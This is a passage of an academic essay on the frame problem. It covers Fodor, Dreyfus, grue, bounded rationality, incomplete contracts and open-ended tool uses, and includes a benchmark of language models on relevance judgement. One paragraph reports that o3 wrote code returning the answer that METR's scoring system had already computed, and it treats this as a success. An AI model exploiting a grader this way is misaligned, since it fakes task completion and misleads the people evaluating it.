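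People constantly decide what is relevant. Dennett describes making a turkey sandwich and pouring a beer at midnight, which requires knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread the mayonnaise. Nobody goes through such facts one by one, yet a person who learned that the turkey was poisoned would change the plan. For this reason Dennett considers the frame problem "everyone's problem" and credits artificial intelligence with discovering it.

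### Fodor's argument that anything may matter

Fodor thought that the frame problem might defeat any attempt to explain thinking as computation. His argument contrasts thinking with perception. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to somebody who knows they are the same length, so perception does not use everything a person knows. Fodor calls a process "encapsulated" if it can use only a limited store of information.

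By contrast, when a chess player is thinking about a move, the choice may depend on the position, what the opponent probably believes, and whether the player even wants to win. *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) describes two properties that Fodor attributes to thought. It is "isotropic", meaning that evidence for a belief can come from anything a person knows. Fodor's example is that "our botany constrains our astronomy". Thought is also "Quineian", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well the evidence supports one belief depends on all the other beliefs taken together.

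The argument is roughly this:

1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. So nobody can mark out in advance a limited set of beliefs that is sure to contain everything relevant to a decision.
3. The only computations that anybody understands are local, in that each works with a limited set of information.
4. So no computation that anybody understands will reliably find what is relevant.

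The premise that anything may matter is plausible. In the case described earlier, the fault in an age check came from when the test read the clock, which a programmer would have little reason to consider. An agent that can't rule anything out in advance doesn't know when to stop thinking, a difficulty Fodor compares to Hamlet's.

Not everybody accepts that this is still the frame problem. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) calls Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" of the reinterpretations. It says that taking this version too seriously is a mistake, but that the underlying concerns are worth addressing.

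Drew McDermott's reply was the "sleeping dog" strategy of STRIPS, which updates only the facts that an action affects. McDermott can accept that anything may matter, but he rejects the unstated assumption in Fodor's argument that a robot must check a belief before continuing to rely on it. This would save R1D1 from its endless proofs, but the strategy still requires a way to identify which facts the action affects. A robot that updated only the positions of the wagon and the battery would take the bomb out of the room too, as R1 did.

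Another reply questions the premise about local computation. An internet search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second, because it uses an index. A process can therefore have access to a vast store of information without reading through it. With an index, R1 could have looked up everything on the wagon before moving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that somebody has to supply the search terms. "What is on the wagon?" is a good query for a robot that moves wagons, but the query that would lead a programmer from a failing age check to the clock is much less obvious.

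Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that many specialized processes work in parallel and that a shared "global workspace" brings together their contributions from different domains, so no single process has to choose the query. Their proposal also challenges the premise about local computation, since local processes might together do what none could do alone. The system would still miss a fact that none of the processes identified as important.

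McDermott also pointed out that people make mistakes. A beginner at chess can see the whole board and know all the rules, yet still overlook the consequences of a move. This reply lowers the standard a machine has to meet without disputing Fodor's premises, because a machine that sometimes misses a relevant fact may be no worse than a person. Fodor answered that human limits don't explain how to decide which information to leave out. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, develops this into a dilemma about mental shortcuts. If an agent has to judge when a shortcut is appropriate, it already needs a sense of relevance. If it uses the shortcut regardless of context, there is no reason to expect the information it ignores to be irrelevant.

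Dietrich and Fields go further than McDermott and argue that no physical system could be both isotropic and Quineian in Fodor's sense. Any computing device uses some subset of its information, and it can't choose that subset by relevance, because relevance usually becomes clear only afterwards. They write that if people could tell in advance, we would already know which information is relevant to curing AIDS. On this view, human thought lacks the properties Fodor attributed to it, and its success is not the kind of mystery he described.

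This seems to be the most damaging objection. It helps the builders of agents by removing a reason to think that machines can't judge relevance as well as people do. But it is less help to anyone who wants a guarantee, since it also implies that neither people nor machines can be sure they have considered everything relevant.

### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, argued that a computer could not even begin to decide what is relevant. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, he describes a program that has to recognize two dots in a picture as eyes. To do that, it must already have recognized a face, which requires picking out features such as hair from the shadows and highlights. It can tell that these are the features to look for only if it knows that the picture shows, say, a domestic scene. It must recognize that scene by its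 own relevant features, and it must classify the scene as social rather than meteorological so that it attends to the people and not the clouds. Because the program needs a wider context at every stage to determine which features count, it faces a "regress of contexts".

Wheeler adds a related puzzle from Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A system can't retrieve information first and then decide whether it is relevant, because it would have to retrieve everything, as R2D1 did. But it is hard to see how the system could judge the information before retrieving it.

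One possible answer is that the regress stops somewhere, as it does in a closed environment. Wheeler accepts that the designer can identify every context that could arise there and every factor that could be relevant in each, so that the frame problem is merely a nuisance. The regress is a problem in open environments, where the number of contexts is indefinite.

Wheeler responds by questioning Dreyfus's starting point, that a system identifies its context by applying rules to internal descriptions. Dreyfus also blamed this assumption, and thought that people don't work that way. Wheeler draws on situated robotics, an approach associated with Rodney Brooks. Its robots rely on close links between sensing and movement and much less on a detailed internal model. Wheeler divides the frame problem into two parts. One is the "intra-context" problem of acting flexibly within a single context, which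 special-purpose links between sensing and acting might deal with. A robot built this way for one kind of situation never has to work out which situation it is in, so the regress doesn't begin.

The "inter-context" problem is how to adapt to new contexts when there is no fixed number of them. To address this, Wheeler proposes systems in which each part continuously influences many others and is influenced by them. The whole system can then reorganize itself as circumstances change, without a rule for recognizing the new context.

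Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features mean. This is a serious limitation in open environments, because the designers had to choose the features when they built the robot. Wheeler's proposal for moving between contexts avoids the objection, but it mainly describes how a system could change without following a rule. It doesn't explain why the system would settle into the right context.

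### Fridgeons, grue and the ugly duckling

Both the sleeping dog strategy and the logicians' assumption of inertia rely on the observation that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Fodor doubted that this observation means anything definite. Suppose we call a particle a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. Turning on the refrigerator then changes every particle in the universe, because each one becomes a fridgeon.

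Logic can handle this with a single axiom stating that everything is a fridgeon when the refrigerator is on and nothing is when it is off. The difficulty is explaining why changes in being a fridgeon don't count when we say that most things stay the same.

Nelson Goodman had raised a similar difficulty about learning from experience. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours after that date. In both cases a sensible conclusion depends on choosing sensible predicates (terms, such as "is green", that are true of some things and false of others).

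Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" gives this an exact form. If there is a predicate for every possible way of grouping d distinct objects, then any two of the objects share exactly 2^(d−2) predicates. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* discusses the theorem and Goodman's short version of the argument.

For d = 4, take a cygnet C and three ducklings, D1, D2 and D3. There are 2⁴ = 16 groups, counting the empty one. The groups that contain both the cygnet and the first duckling are:

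- {C, D1}
- {C, D1, D2}
- {C, D1, D3}
- {C, D1, D2, D3}

The first two ducklings also share four groups: {D1, D2}, {D1, D2, C}, {D1, D2, D3} and {D1, D2, D3, C}. So the cygnet has as much in common with a duckling as two ducklings have with each other. In general, a group containing two chosen objects can include or exclude each of the other d − 2 objects, so any two objects share 2^(d−2) groups.

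The same count applies to the states of a room before and after an action. Suppose a room has a light that is on or off and a door that is open or shut, which gives four possible states and 16 predicates. For any two different states, four predicates are true of both, four are false of both, and eight are true of only one. Any action that changes the room therefore changes the truth value of exactly half of the predicates.

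If the vocabulary is smaller, the answer depends on which predicates the vocabulary contains. Let "matched" mean that the light is on and the door is open, or that the light is off and the door is shut. The room starts with the light off and the door shut.

| Action | Using "light on" and "door open" | Using "light on" and "matched" | Using all 16 predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | 1 of 2 change | 2 of 2 change | 8 of 16 change |
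| Turn on the light and open the door | 2 of 2 change | 1 of 2 changes | 8 of 16 change |

Each of the two small vocabularies can describe every state of the room, but which action changes more depends on the vocabulary used. "Most things stay unchanged" is therefore true only relative to a choice of predicates.

A designer who lists relevant features has already chosen a vocabulary, and that choice also affects how many relevant features there are. If a robot only has to keep a cat from leaving through the door, the first vocabulary contains one relevant feature, "door open". In the second, both features are relevant, because changing either one while holding the other fixed opens or shuts the door.

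One way to resist the theorem is to deny that every grouping corresponds to a real property. Blumson argues that many well-motivated theories of this kind don't avoid the absurd conclusion, and prefers to weight properties by how natural or important they are. People do something similar in practice, since "door open" is a more useful description than "matched" for most purposes. But a designer's weights depend partly on what people want and what the agent can do, and both can change from one task to the next.

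### Do language models have the problem?

Dennett's robots and the programs that Dreyfus criticized worked from hand-written descriptions and rules, whereas language models learn from text. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), a survey of the limits of general AI, maintains that AI still cannot tell important factors from unimportant ones on its own. But there are reasons to think that learning has changed the problem.

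The main reason is a mechanism called attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that a language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a series of numbers. Each layer of the model updates these numbers with information from the other words, giving more weight to those that are more relevant in context. The model can use this to connect "it" with "class" in the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy".

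A model of this kind refines its representation of all the words together, a little at each layer, so it doesn't need to identify the context before it can interpret the words. This removes one of the assumptions behind Dreyfus's regress. Nobody has to specify beforehand which words may bear on which others either, although Fodor's premise about local computation would suggest that somebody must. However, the model can use only what is in the input and what it learned in training, so an agent can't attend to the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

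Learning from human writing probably also helps a model choose predicates. People write constantly about green things and hardly ever about grue ones, so training on their writing should favor "green".

None of this guarantees that models judge relevance well. Millière and Buckner give a 2023 example of models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but failed on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Researchers often interpret such failures as oversensitivity to irrelevant details. People have related weaknesses, such as accepting an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner also warn that a model can score well by relying on superficial patterns or because the test was in its training data, and can score badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

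Oka (2025) tried to test language models directly on the frame problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

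Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models, counting two versions of one model separately. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, giving up to ten points for each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
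| Phi-3, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 |

The difference between the four large commercial models and the small open ones is too big to be explained by uneven marking. The order of the top four is less certain, because the only marker was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models being tested. Oka hid the models' names from GPT-4o but had no human markers to check its marks against. All of these models are much less capable than those available at the end of 2026.

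The test does measure something worthwhile, because answering well requires revising what counts as relevant when the goal changes. The delayed trains don't matter to a visitor walking to the library, but they do once the visitor wants to catch a train.

But the prompt also makes the task easier by supplying ten facts and telling the model to sort them. Even R1 might have survived if someone had given it ten facts, including that the bomb was on the wagon, and asked which ones affected its plan. The prompt omits a map and the library's opening hours, and none of the six criteria is specifically about noticing such omissions. A test like this can show that a model sorts the facts it receives, but not that an agent in a city would notice the unstable building without being told about it.

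Agents' behavior in working environments is better evidence on that point. o3 wrote code that returned the answer METR's scoring system had already computed, although the instructions presumably hadn't listed that answer as something to consider. This success is evidence against the idea that no computation could find a relevant fact unless somebody had first narrowed the search, but it doesn't show how many relevant facts the same agent overlooks.

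### What the designers get

Dietrich and Fields distinguish two perspectives on the frame problem. From the inside, it is the agent's problem of revising its beliefs correctly and efficiently, and from the outside, it is the designer's problem of giving the agent what it needs to do so. When designers wrote every rule by hand, they could solve the agent's problem only by solving their own, and the rules they wrote were a list of what they considered relevant. Training can solve much of the agent's problem without producing such a list.

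Designers could not extract the full list from a trained model with the usual method. Millière and Buckner describe this method, which is to train a simple classifier, or "probe", to predict some feature from the model's internal activity. Researchers need examples for which they already know the feature's correct value, and they would have none for a feature that nobody has thought of. In a well-known study, researchers used probes to recover the state of the board from a model trained only on the moves of Othello games. They knew what to look for because Othello has a board with a fixed set of squares.

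They could also ask the agent to list everything that might matter. The list might well include features the designers had missed, which would make it useful. But an agent can respond to a fact when it comes up without having listed it beforehand. Dennett's snack-maker would react at once to news that the beer was explosive or that the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise, but would be unlikely to put either on a list of things to check before making a sandwich.

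## Why limited reasoners leave features out

Few people test a knife before making a sandwich, and doing so would usually waste time. Theories of *bounded rationality*, which concern how people or machines with limited time, memory and information should make decisions, generalize this point. They imply that a limited reasoner is often right to leave features out of its model, because representing each one takes time or memory.

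### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticized the usual picture of rational choice, in which a person knows every possible outcome of every action and can say exactly how good each one would be. Simon pointed out that this picture leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences", and that there was no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations. He suggested that they deliberately simplify their model of a situation until they can handle it.

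One way to simplify a decision is to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Somebody selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. Economists now call this *satisficing*. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon's main reply was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next.

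Simon also tried a similar method on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He looked for a clearly winning position and then checked the replies that might prevent it, which meant examining fewer than 100 sequences in each case.

Simon's discussion of chess was about leaving out lines of play, but satisficing can also leave out features. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This person may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away with a generous rewards program and end up in a barely acceptable one. The rewards program had no effect on the choice because it was not one of the conditions.

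A traveler who has already compared two rooms has no obvious reason to book the worse one, but can reasonably stop adding features to the comparison once it seems good enough, and then pick the best room according to those features. For this kind of reason, Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, argues that satisficing makes more sense as a way to choose a model than as a way to choose an action within one.

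### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage had reached a similar view from the opposite starting point. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the best-known axioms for decisions under uncertainty. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if they assign a probability to every state of the world and maximize expected utility. Savage's proverb for this approach was "Look before you leap", as quoted in his son's article *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Probability Management, 2020). Savage contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

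Taken literally, "look before you leap" would mean choosing a single plan for the rest of your life that covers everything that might happen. Savage thought even a picnic was too complicated to plan this way. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world. Binmore explains that the theory's axioms require only that a person's judgments be consistent. To make them consistent, the person has to consider how they would react to every piece of information they might receive, and revise their gut feelings until no conflicts remain. Nobody can do this when there are too many possibilities to go through.

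A *small world* is a simplified description that groups together many states of the *grand world*, which is the world in full detail. A small world for planning a picnic might contain only two states, sun and rain. Each covers countless grand-world states that differ in details such as the traffic and the number of wasps. "A picnic in the sun" looks like a definite outcome in the small world, but it is a gamble in the grand world because how the picnic goes still depends on those details.

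A small world represents the grand world correctly only if the probabilities implied by a person's choices in it match those in the grand world. This can fail even if the choices are consistent. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, and someone can win a ticket to an outdoor swimming pool that is worth $3 to them in the sun and $1 in the rain. A bet that pays the ticket if it is sunny is worth 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, and a bet that pays it if it rains is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the small world treats "having a ticket" as a single outcome with a fixed value, the person's choices imply that sun is three times as likely as rain, which puts the probability of sun at 75% instead of 50%.

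To avoid this, the difference in value between any two small-world outcomes has to be the same, on average, in every small-world state. Here, the difference between having a ticket and not having one is $3 in one state and $1 in the other. Checking this condition, though, requires information about the grand world, which the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. Savage thought people were unlikely to be badly misled, but he admitted he had no practical test for it.

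### When a feature is worth adding

Bounded rationality suggests a simple rule for building a model: add a feature if it should improve decisions by more than it costs to represent. Let V(M) be the expected utility, in the actual environment, of the action that looks best on model M. If representing feature i costs cᵢ, then the rule is to add it when

V(M with i) − V(M) > cᵢ

Suppose the testers of the age-checking program plan 1,000 runs, and adding any one feature to their test environment takes eight hours. Leaving out the clock would again waste 10 hours, at an hour for each spoiled run, so they should add it. Leaving out the machine's language setting would spoil one run in 200 and waste five hours, so they should not add it. If they planned 10,000 runs, leaving out the language setting would waste 50 hours, and they should add that too.

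Now suppose there are 100 features like the language setting. Each omission was sensible, but together they lose the testers 500 hours over 1,000 runs. Adding all the features would take 800 hours, so the testers are right to leave them out, even though the model gap is wide both by count and by expected loss.

The rule can go wrong when features interact. Suppose the agent needs 50 minutes for a task and the testers allow 60, but they have left out eight sources of delay, such as a slow disk, that add two minutes each. Any one delay would fit into the spare ten minutes, so each seems safe to ignore. Together they add 16 minutes, and every run fails. Extending the limit to allow for one delay wouldn't help, because 62 minutes is still less than the 66 the agent needs, but allowing for three would. If measuring each delay takes an hour and the failed runs waste 40 hours, the testers should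 spend three hours to save 40, but a rule that considers one feature at a time would never lead them to do so.

In a 1984 talk, published in Slovak as *Cesta k inteligencii* (2024), Dennett compared this kind of problem to rounding errors. Simplifications that are harmless individually can accumulate into a large error. Testers could evaluate groups of features to catch such errors, but 100 features form about 10³⁰ groups.

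### Do people follow the rule?

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes a research program that treats human thinking as the best use of limited computing power. Two studies in this tradition apply the trade-off between benefit and computation to the features people ignore.

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, assume that a person knows a large network of causes and effects but uses only a small part of it for any one question. Let P be the probabilities given by the full network and P* those given by a smaller one. The best small network is the one that minimizes

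KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information about the answer we lose by using P* instead of P. The second measures the resources needed to use the smaller network.

In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, someone infers whether today's air pressure is high or low from a record of sunny and cloudy days that could stretch back forever. The pressure stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and the sky matches it with probability 0.8. Icard and Goodman penalized the model 0.02 bits of information for each day it included. When they varied how strongly one day's pressure depends on the previous day's, the best model never included more than three days.

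Another example concerns Mary, who is wearing cycling gloves. She may be going cycling, in which case she will have her bicycle with her, or she may have lost her usual gloves. With one set of numbers, the full network gives a probability of 67% that she has her bicycle. A network that leaves out the lost gloves gives 95%, which is much too high. Yet the smaller network leads to better guesses if the person guesses at random in proportion to these probabilities. They will be right about 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the full network, because they choose the likelier answer more often. (Somebody who always chose the likelier answer would be right 67% of the time with either network.)

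Icard and Goodman then discussed earlier experiments, which found that people often ignore other possible causes when they predict an effect from a cause. People do this much less when they infer a cause from its effect. The table shows the average harm from ignoring another cause in each case.

| Measure of harm | Predicting an effect | Diagnosing a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost, in bits | 0.357 | 0.916 |
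| Utility lost by somebody who calculates exactly | 0.174 | 0.378 |
| Utility lost by somebody who guesses from one random sample | 0.198 | 0.044 |

On the first two measures, people ignore other causes where this does less harm, as the cost-benefit rule would suggest. The third measure gives the opposite result, so the explanation works only if people calculate fairly accurately. People also ignore other causes in some cases where this leads to serious mistakes. Icard and Goodman suggest that people may choose how much detail to use for a general type of question rather than for each case.

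*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence, because it reports experiments designed to test the rule. It defines the value of a simplified map as the utility of the resulting plan when someone carries it out in the real environment, minus the number of causes and effects on the map. For example, a person who plans to pull a coffee table across the living room but forgets about the couch may back into it.

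In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven blue obstacles, all visible. Afterwards, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they tended to report more awareness of those that belonged on the best simplified map. In another experiment, some obstacles were far from the best route but important for finding it. The model also helped predict which obstacles people remembered in that experiment, so they weren't just remembering the ones close to their path.

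Ho and colleagues also checked whether looking at the maze or moving through it could explain the results. One control group saw the same patterns for the same length of time but did an unrelated task. Another followed breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route, making the same moves without planning them. The model still helped explain the original participants' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants pointed at them with the mouse, and the model helped predict which ones they looked at and for how long. Ho and colleagues compared the model with ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal, and it was one of the two best single predictors on all nine measures.

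This is good evidence that people's simplifications are sensitive to what matters for a plan. But to find the best map, the researchers' program tried all 128 combinations of the seven obstacles and tested each resulting plan in the real maze. People presumably don't do this, and Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good maps. The later *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same approach to driving, where someone who thinks only about the car they are passing may hit another one.

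### Smaller models that predict better

So far, the reason for leaving a feature out has been the cost of including it. Dietterich's advice to oversimplify when data are scarce has a statistical basis, which would apply even if adding features were free. A model's expected squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the error that remains on average, however many samples one takes, because the model is too simple or otherwise wrong. *Variance* is how much the model's predictions would change if it learned from a different sample. *Noise* is the variation in the data that no model can predict. Adding a relevant feature usually reduces bias but increases variance, because the model has to estimate one more thing from the same data.

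Suppose an agent's runs take three minutes longer on average at night than during the day. A model that leaves out the time of day predicts no difference, so its squared error is 3² = 9. A larger model estimates the difference from ten night runs and ten day runs. If run times have a standard deviation of ten minutes, the variance of this estimate is 10²/10 + 10²/10 = 20. The larger model has no bias, so its expected squared error is also 20, more than twice that of the smaller model. With 100 runs of each kind, the variance falls to 2 and the larger model is better. The two models have about the same error at 22 runs of each kind.

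The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses this to defend mental shortcuts. In a 2009 paper, he and Henry Brighton fitted curves to samples of daily temperatures in London. More complicated curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple one best predicted the rest of the year. Gigerenzer argues that, for the same reason, people who use only one or two good clues can outperform a method that weighs every clue. Thorstad calls these "less-is-more effects" and counts them among the reasons shortcuts can be rational. They don't show how to pick the clues, which was Fodor's complaint about shortcuts.

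Like Juba's error estimates, the argument holds only for cases that resemble the sample. A small variance is no reassurance about leftover credentials if no run so far has involved any.

### Contracts with gaps

People who write contracts face a similar choice about what to include. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what should happen in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't state these exceptions.

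Economists have several explanations for gaps in contracts. The parties may not have thought of an event, such as a hurricane, or may have decided that a clause about it wasn't worth the lawyer's time. They may have seen no point in mentioning facts that a court couldn't verify. They may also expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in an AI system's reward function, which assigns a score to its behavior, for much the same reasons. Designers fail to think of something, or decide it would take too long to program. They may want to reward something that no known training method can teach, or plan to revise the rewards after seeing how the system behaves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In every case but the first, the designers had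 considered the feature, so the cost-benefit rule could justify leaving it out.

Courts and customs make gaps in human contracts less dangerous by supplying terms that the parties left out. Most sellers, for example, would know without being told that they shouldn't deliver rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on how to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. Language models have made this more realistic than it was in 2018, because they are trained on text full of such customs. However, a model may be able to describe a custom without following it, and some gaps aren't covered by any custom.

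### Deciding how to decide

One objection to the cost-benefit rule is that applying it also takes time. A reasoner could first decide whether a feature is worth evaluating, but that decision takes time too, and so does deciding whether to make it. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin describes the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of a person choosing between $100 and an unknown prize. The prize is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 otherwise. The person can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. They could try to calculate the answer, but may not know how long that would take. They could buy a book about algorithms, but may not know whether it would help.

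Lipman starts with the set of available actions and adds every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about them. These additions bring new uncertainty, so he adds ways of reducing that too, and so on. He proves that if this continues long enough, the process produces a set of options that includes every available way of thinking about those options. An ordinary infinite sequence of steps is generally too short, because a new procedure could draw on all of those steps at once. The person then chooses whichever option in the final set seems best, and there is no higher level left to consider.

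Lipman's proof shows that the idea of an optimal way to decide is coherent, but the proof has little practical use. Lipman acknowledges that it doesn't show how to construct the set. It also takes the person's view of the situation as given, however inaccurate. If that view leaves out something important, the best option according to it may be terrible.

Thorstad objects that Lipman's endless hierarchy has little to do with the decisions that limited reasoners face. He judges each level separately, asking whether a hotel room was the best choice and, as a separate question, whether satisficing was a sensible way to choose it. People can deliberate only about the first few levels, and deliberating at the twelfth would take more effort than it was worth. This seems the more useful reply for designers. Spending a week on a list of features may have been sensible even if the list turns out to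 be missing something important, and designers can see that without settling every higher-level question.

### Features that nobody has considered

The more serious objection is that nobody can calculate what a feature is worth without having thought of it first. The testers could compare five hours of wasted runs with eight hours of work only because they already knew about the language setting. Icard and Goodman acknowledge that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view, since it compares each small network with the full one. In Ho and colleagues' mazes, every obstacle was on the screen or could be found with the mouse.

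One reply is that reasoners can correct their models when something goes wrong. Dennett gives the example of a growing plant. Nobody can see it grow from one moment to the next, so we treat the change as zero. After a few weeks the plant is obviously taller, and anyone who notices this can infer that some changes are too small to see. This kind of correction works well for errors that build up slowly, but it is less helpful if the first sign of an omission is an intrusion that takes 500 hours to clean up.

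Hammond gives a different reply, which is to make one decision at a time and improve the model before each new one. In Hammond's example, an agency wants to deepen a village well. It considers the cost of drilling and the effect on local prices for water, crops and labor. It realizes only afterward that a deeper well might lower the water table under neighboring villages, so it also has to decide whether to pay for a groundwater survey.

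The agency can't model all of the future, so it estimates how good it would be to reach each point where its model stops. Chess programs do something similar when they evaluate a position without playing out the rest of the game. The agency could give a lower value to plans that would be hard to reverse, even without knowing why it might want to reverse them. This goes beyond the original rule because it lets possibilities that nobody has described affect the decision.

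A chess program can base its evaluations on a huge number of finished games, all played under the same rules, but the agency might have to base its estimates on records of only a few dozen wells. If one in five had caused problems that nobody foresaw, the agency could lower its estimate for every new well accordingly, but it couldn't tell from the records whether to spend the survey money on groundwater or on something else.

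## Can a list of relevant features ever be complete?

The agency that wants to deepen the well could keep adding to its survey: groundwater first, then soil, then what the neighboring farmers are likely to do. Several philosophers and scientists think that nobody could ever finish such a list. They start from different places, but this argument captures most of what they have in common:

1. An open environment has no finite inventory of features.
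2. Any of those features may be relevant to some action.
3. A designer can rule a feature irrelevant only by considering it.
4. Designers have finite time.
5. So no designer can list all the relevant features.

The strength of the argument depends on what "may" means. If infinitely many features are relevant, a designer who writes them down one by one will never finish. But if any feature might be relevant and only thirty are, a designer could list all thirty, through skill or luck, but couldn't confirm that the list was complete. On that reading, the premises support a weaker conclusion than the one stated.

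### The uses of a screwdriver

People can invent new descriptions forever, as with "fridgeon" and "matched", but that is a weak reason to accept the first premise. The value of "matched" follows from the light and the door, so a list that includes those two already covers it. A better case for the premise would need features that don't follow from the ones already listed.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors think that no list of an object's uses can be complete. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, note that a screwdriver can also open a can of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or stab someone. *A third transition in science?* adds that you could tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent the spear to local fishermen for 5% of the catch. New uses make new features relevant. For example, a screwdriver in the shed matters to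 a robot guarding a fish pond only if somebody could turn it into a spear.

Kauffman's *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, because the number of uses is indefinite and the uses, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. From this, Kauffman concludes that the frame problem has no algorithmic solution. *A third transition in science?* calls the reasoning a conceptual demonstration rather than a mathematical proof.

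The conclusion doesn't follow, because an algorithm can use any order, natural or not. A program could print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest and going alphabetically within each length. "Wedge a door open" would appear among the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ strings of 17 characters, and every other use anyone could describe in English would eventually appear too. Nearly everything on the list would be gibberish, and the program couldn't identify which entries describe uses that work. Recognizing a use is the hard part, and that has little to do with the lack of a natural order.

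Roli and colleagues use "indefinite" to mean that nobody can know the uses in advance, not that the uses are infinite. This is also a problem, because the definition is close to what the argument is supposed to prove. They do give a separate reason, that one use doesn't imply another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, and you can crack coconuts on its corners, but nobody could deduce the second use from the first.

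A planner can deduce uses from other facts. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to open a coconut with a block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They object that somebody must already have supplied these facts. They compare a computer program to a world of LEGO bricks, which fit together only in certain ways. Once the builder also has tape and a cutter, pieces can have any shape and join anywhere, so no list of bricks and connections limits what is possible. This illustrates the difference between a closed and an open environment.

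Roli and colleagues also claim that no algorithm can discover a use that was not at least implicit in what its programmers gave it, even if the algorithm controls a robot. They would say that some apparent counterexamples only combine elements the program already had. *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023), for example, describes a program that learned about horizontal and vertical reach separately, then made a tool with both when a reward required it. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repurpose objects, also relies on a list. Its instructions for generating uses specify six per part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, and exclude any too rare to matter in practice.

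*Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search algorithm to design circuits on a computer chip. The circuits steered robots by sight, and the algorithm varied the size of their transistors and the connections between them. The resulting circuits depended on indirect electrical effects peculiar to that chip. They worked much less well on another chip, or even on a different part of the same chip, and simplified equivalent circuits didn't reproduce their behavior. An evolutionary search doesn't need a description of such effects, because it tries variations and keeps the ones that score well.

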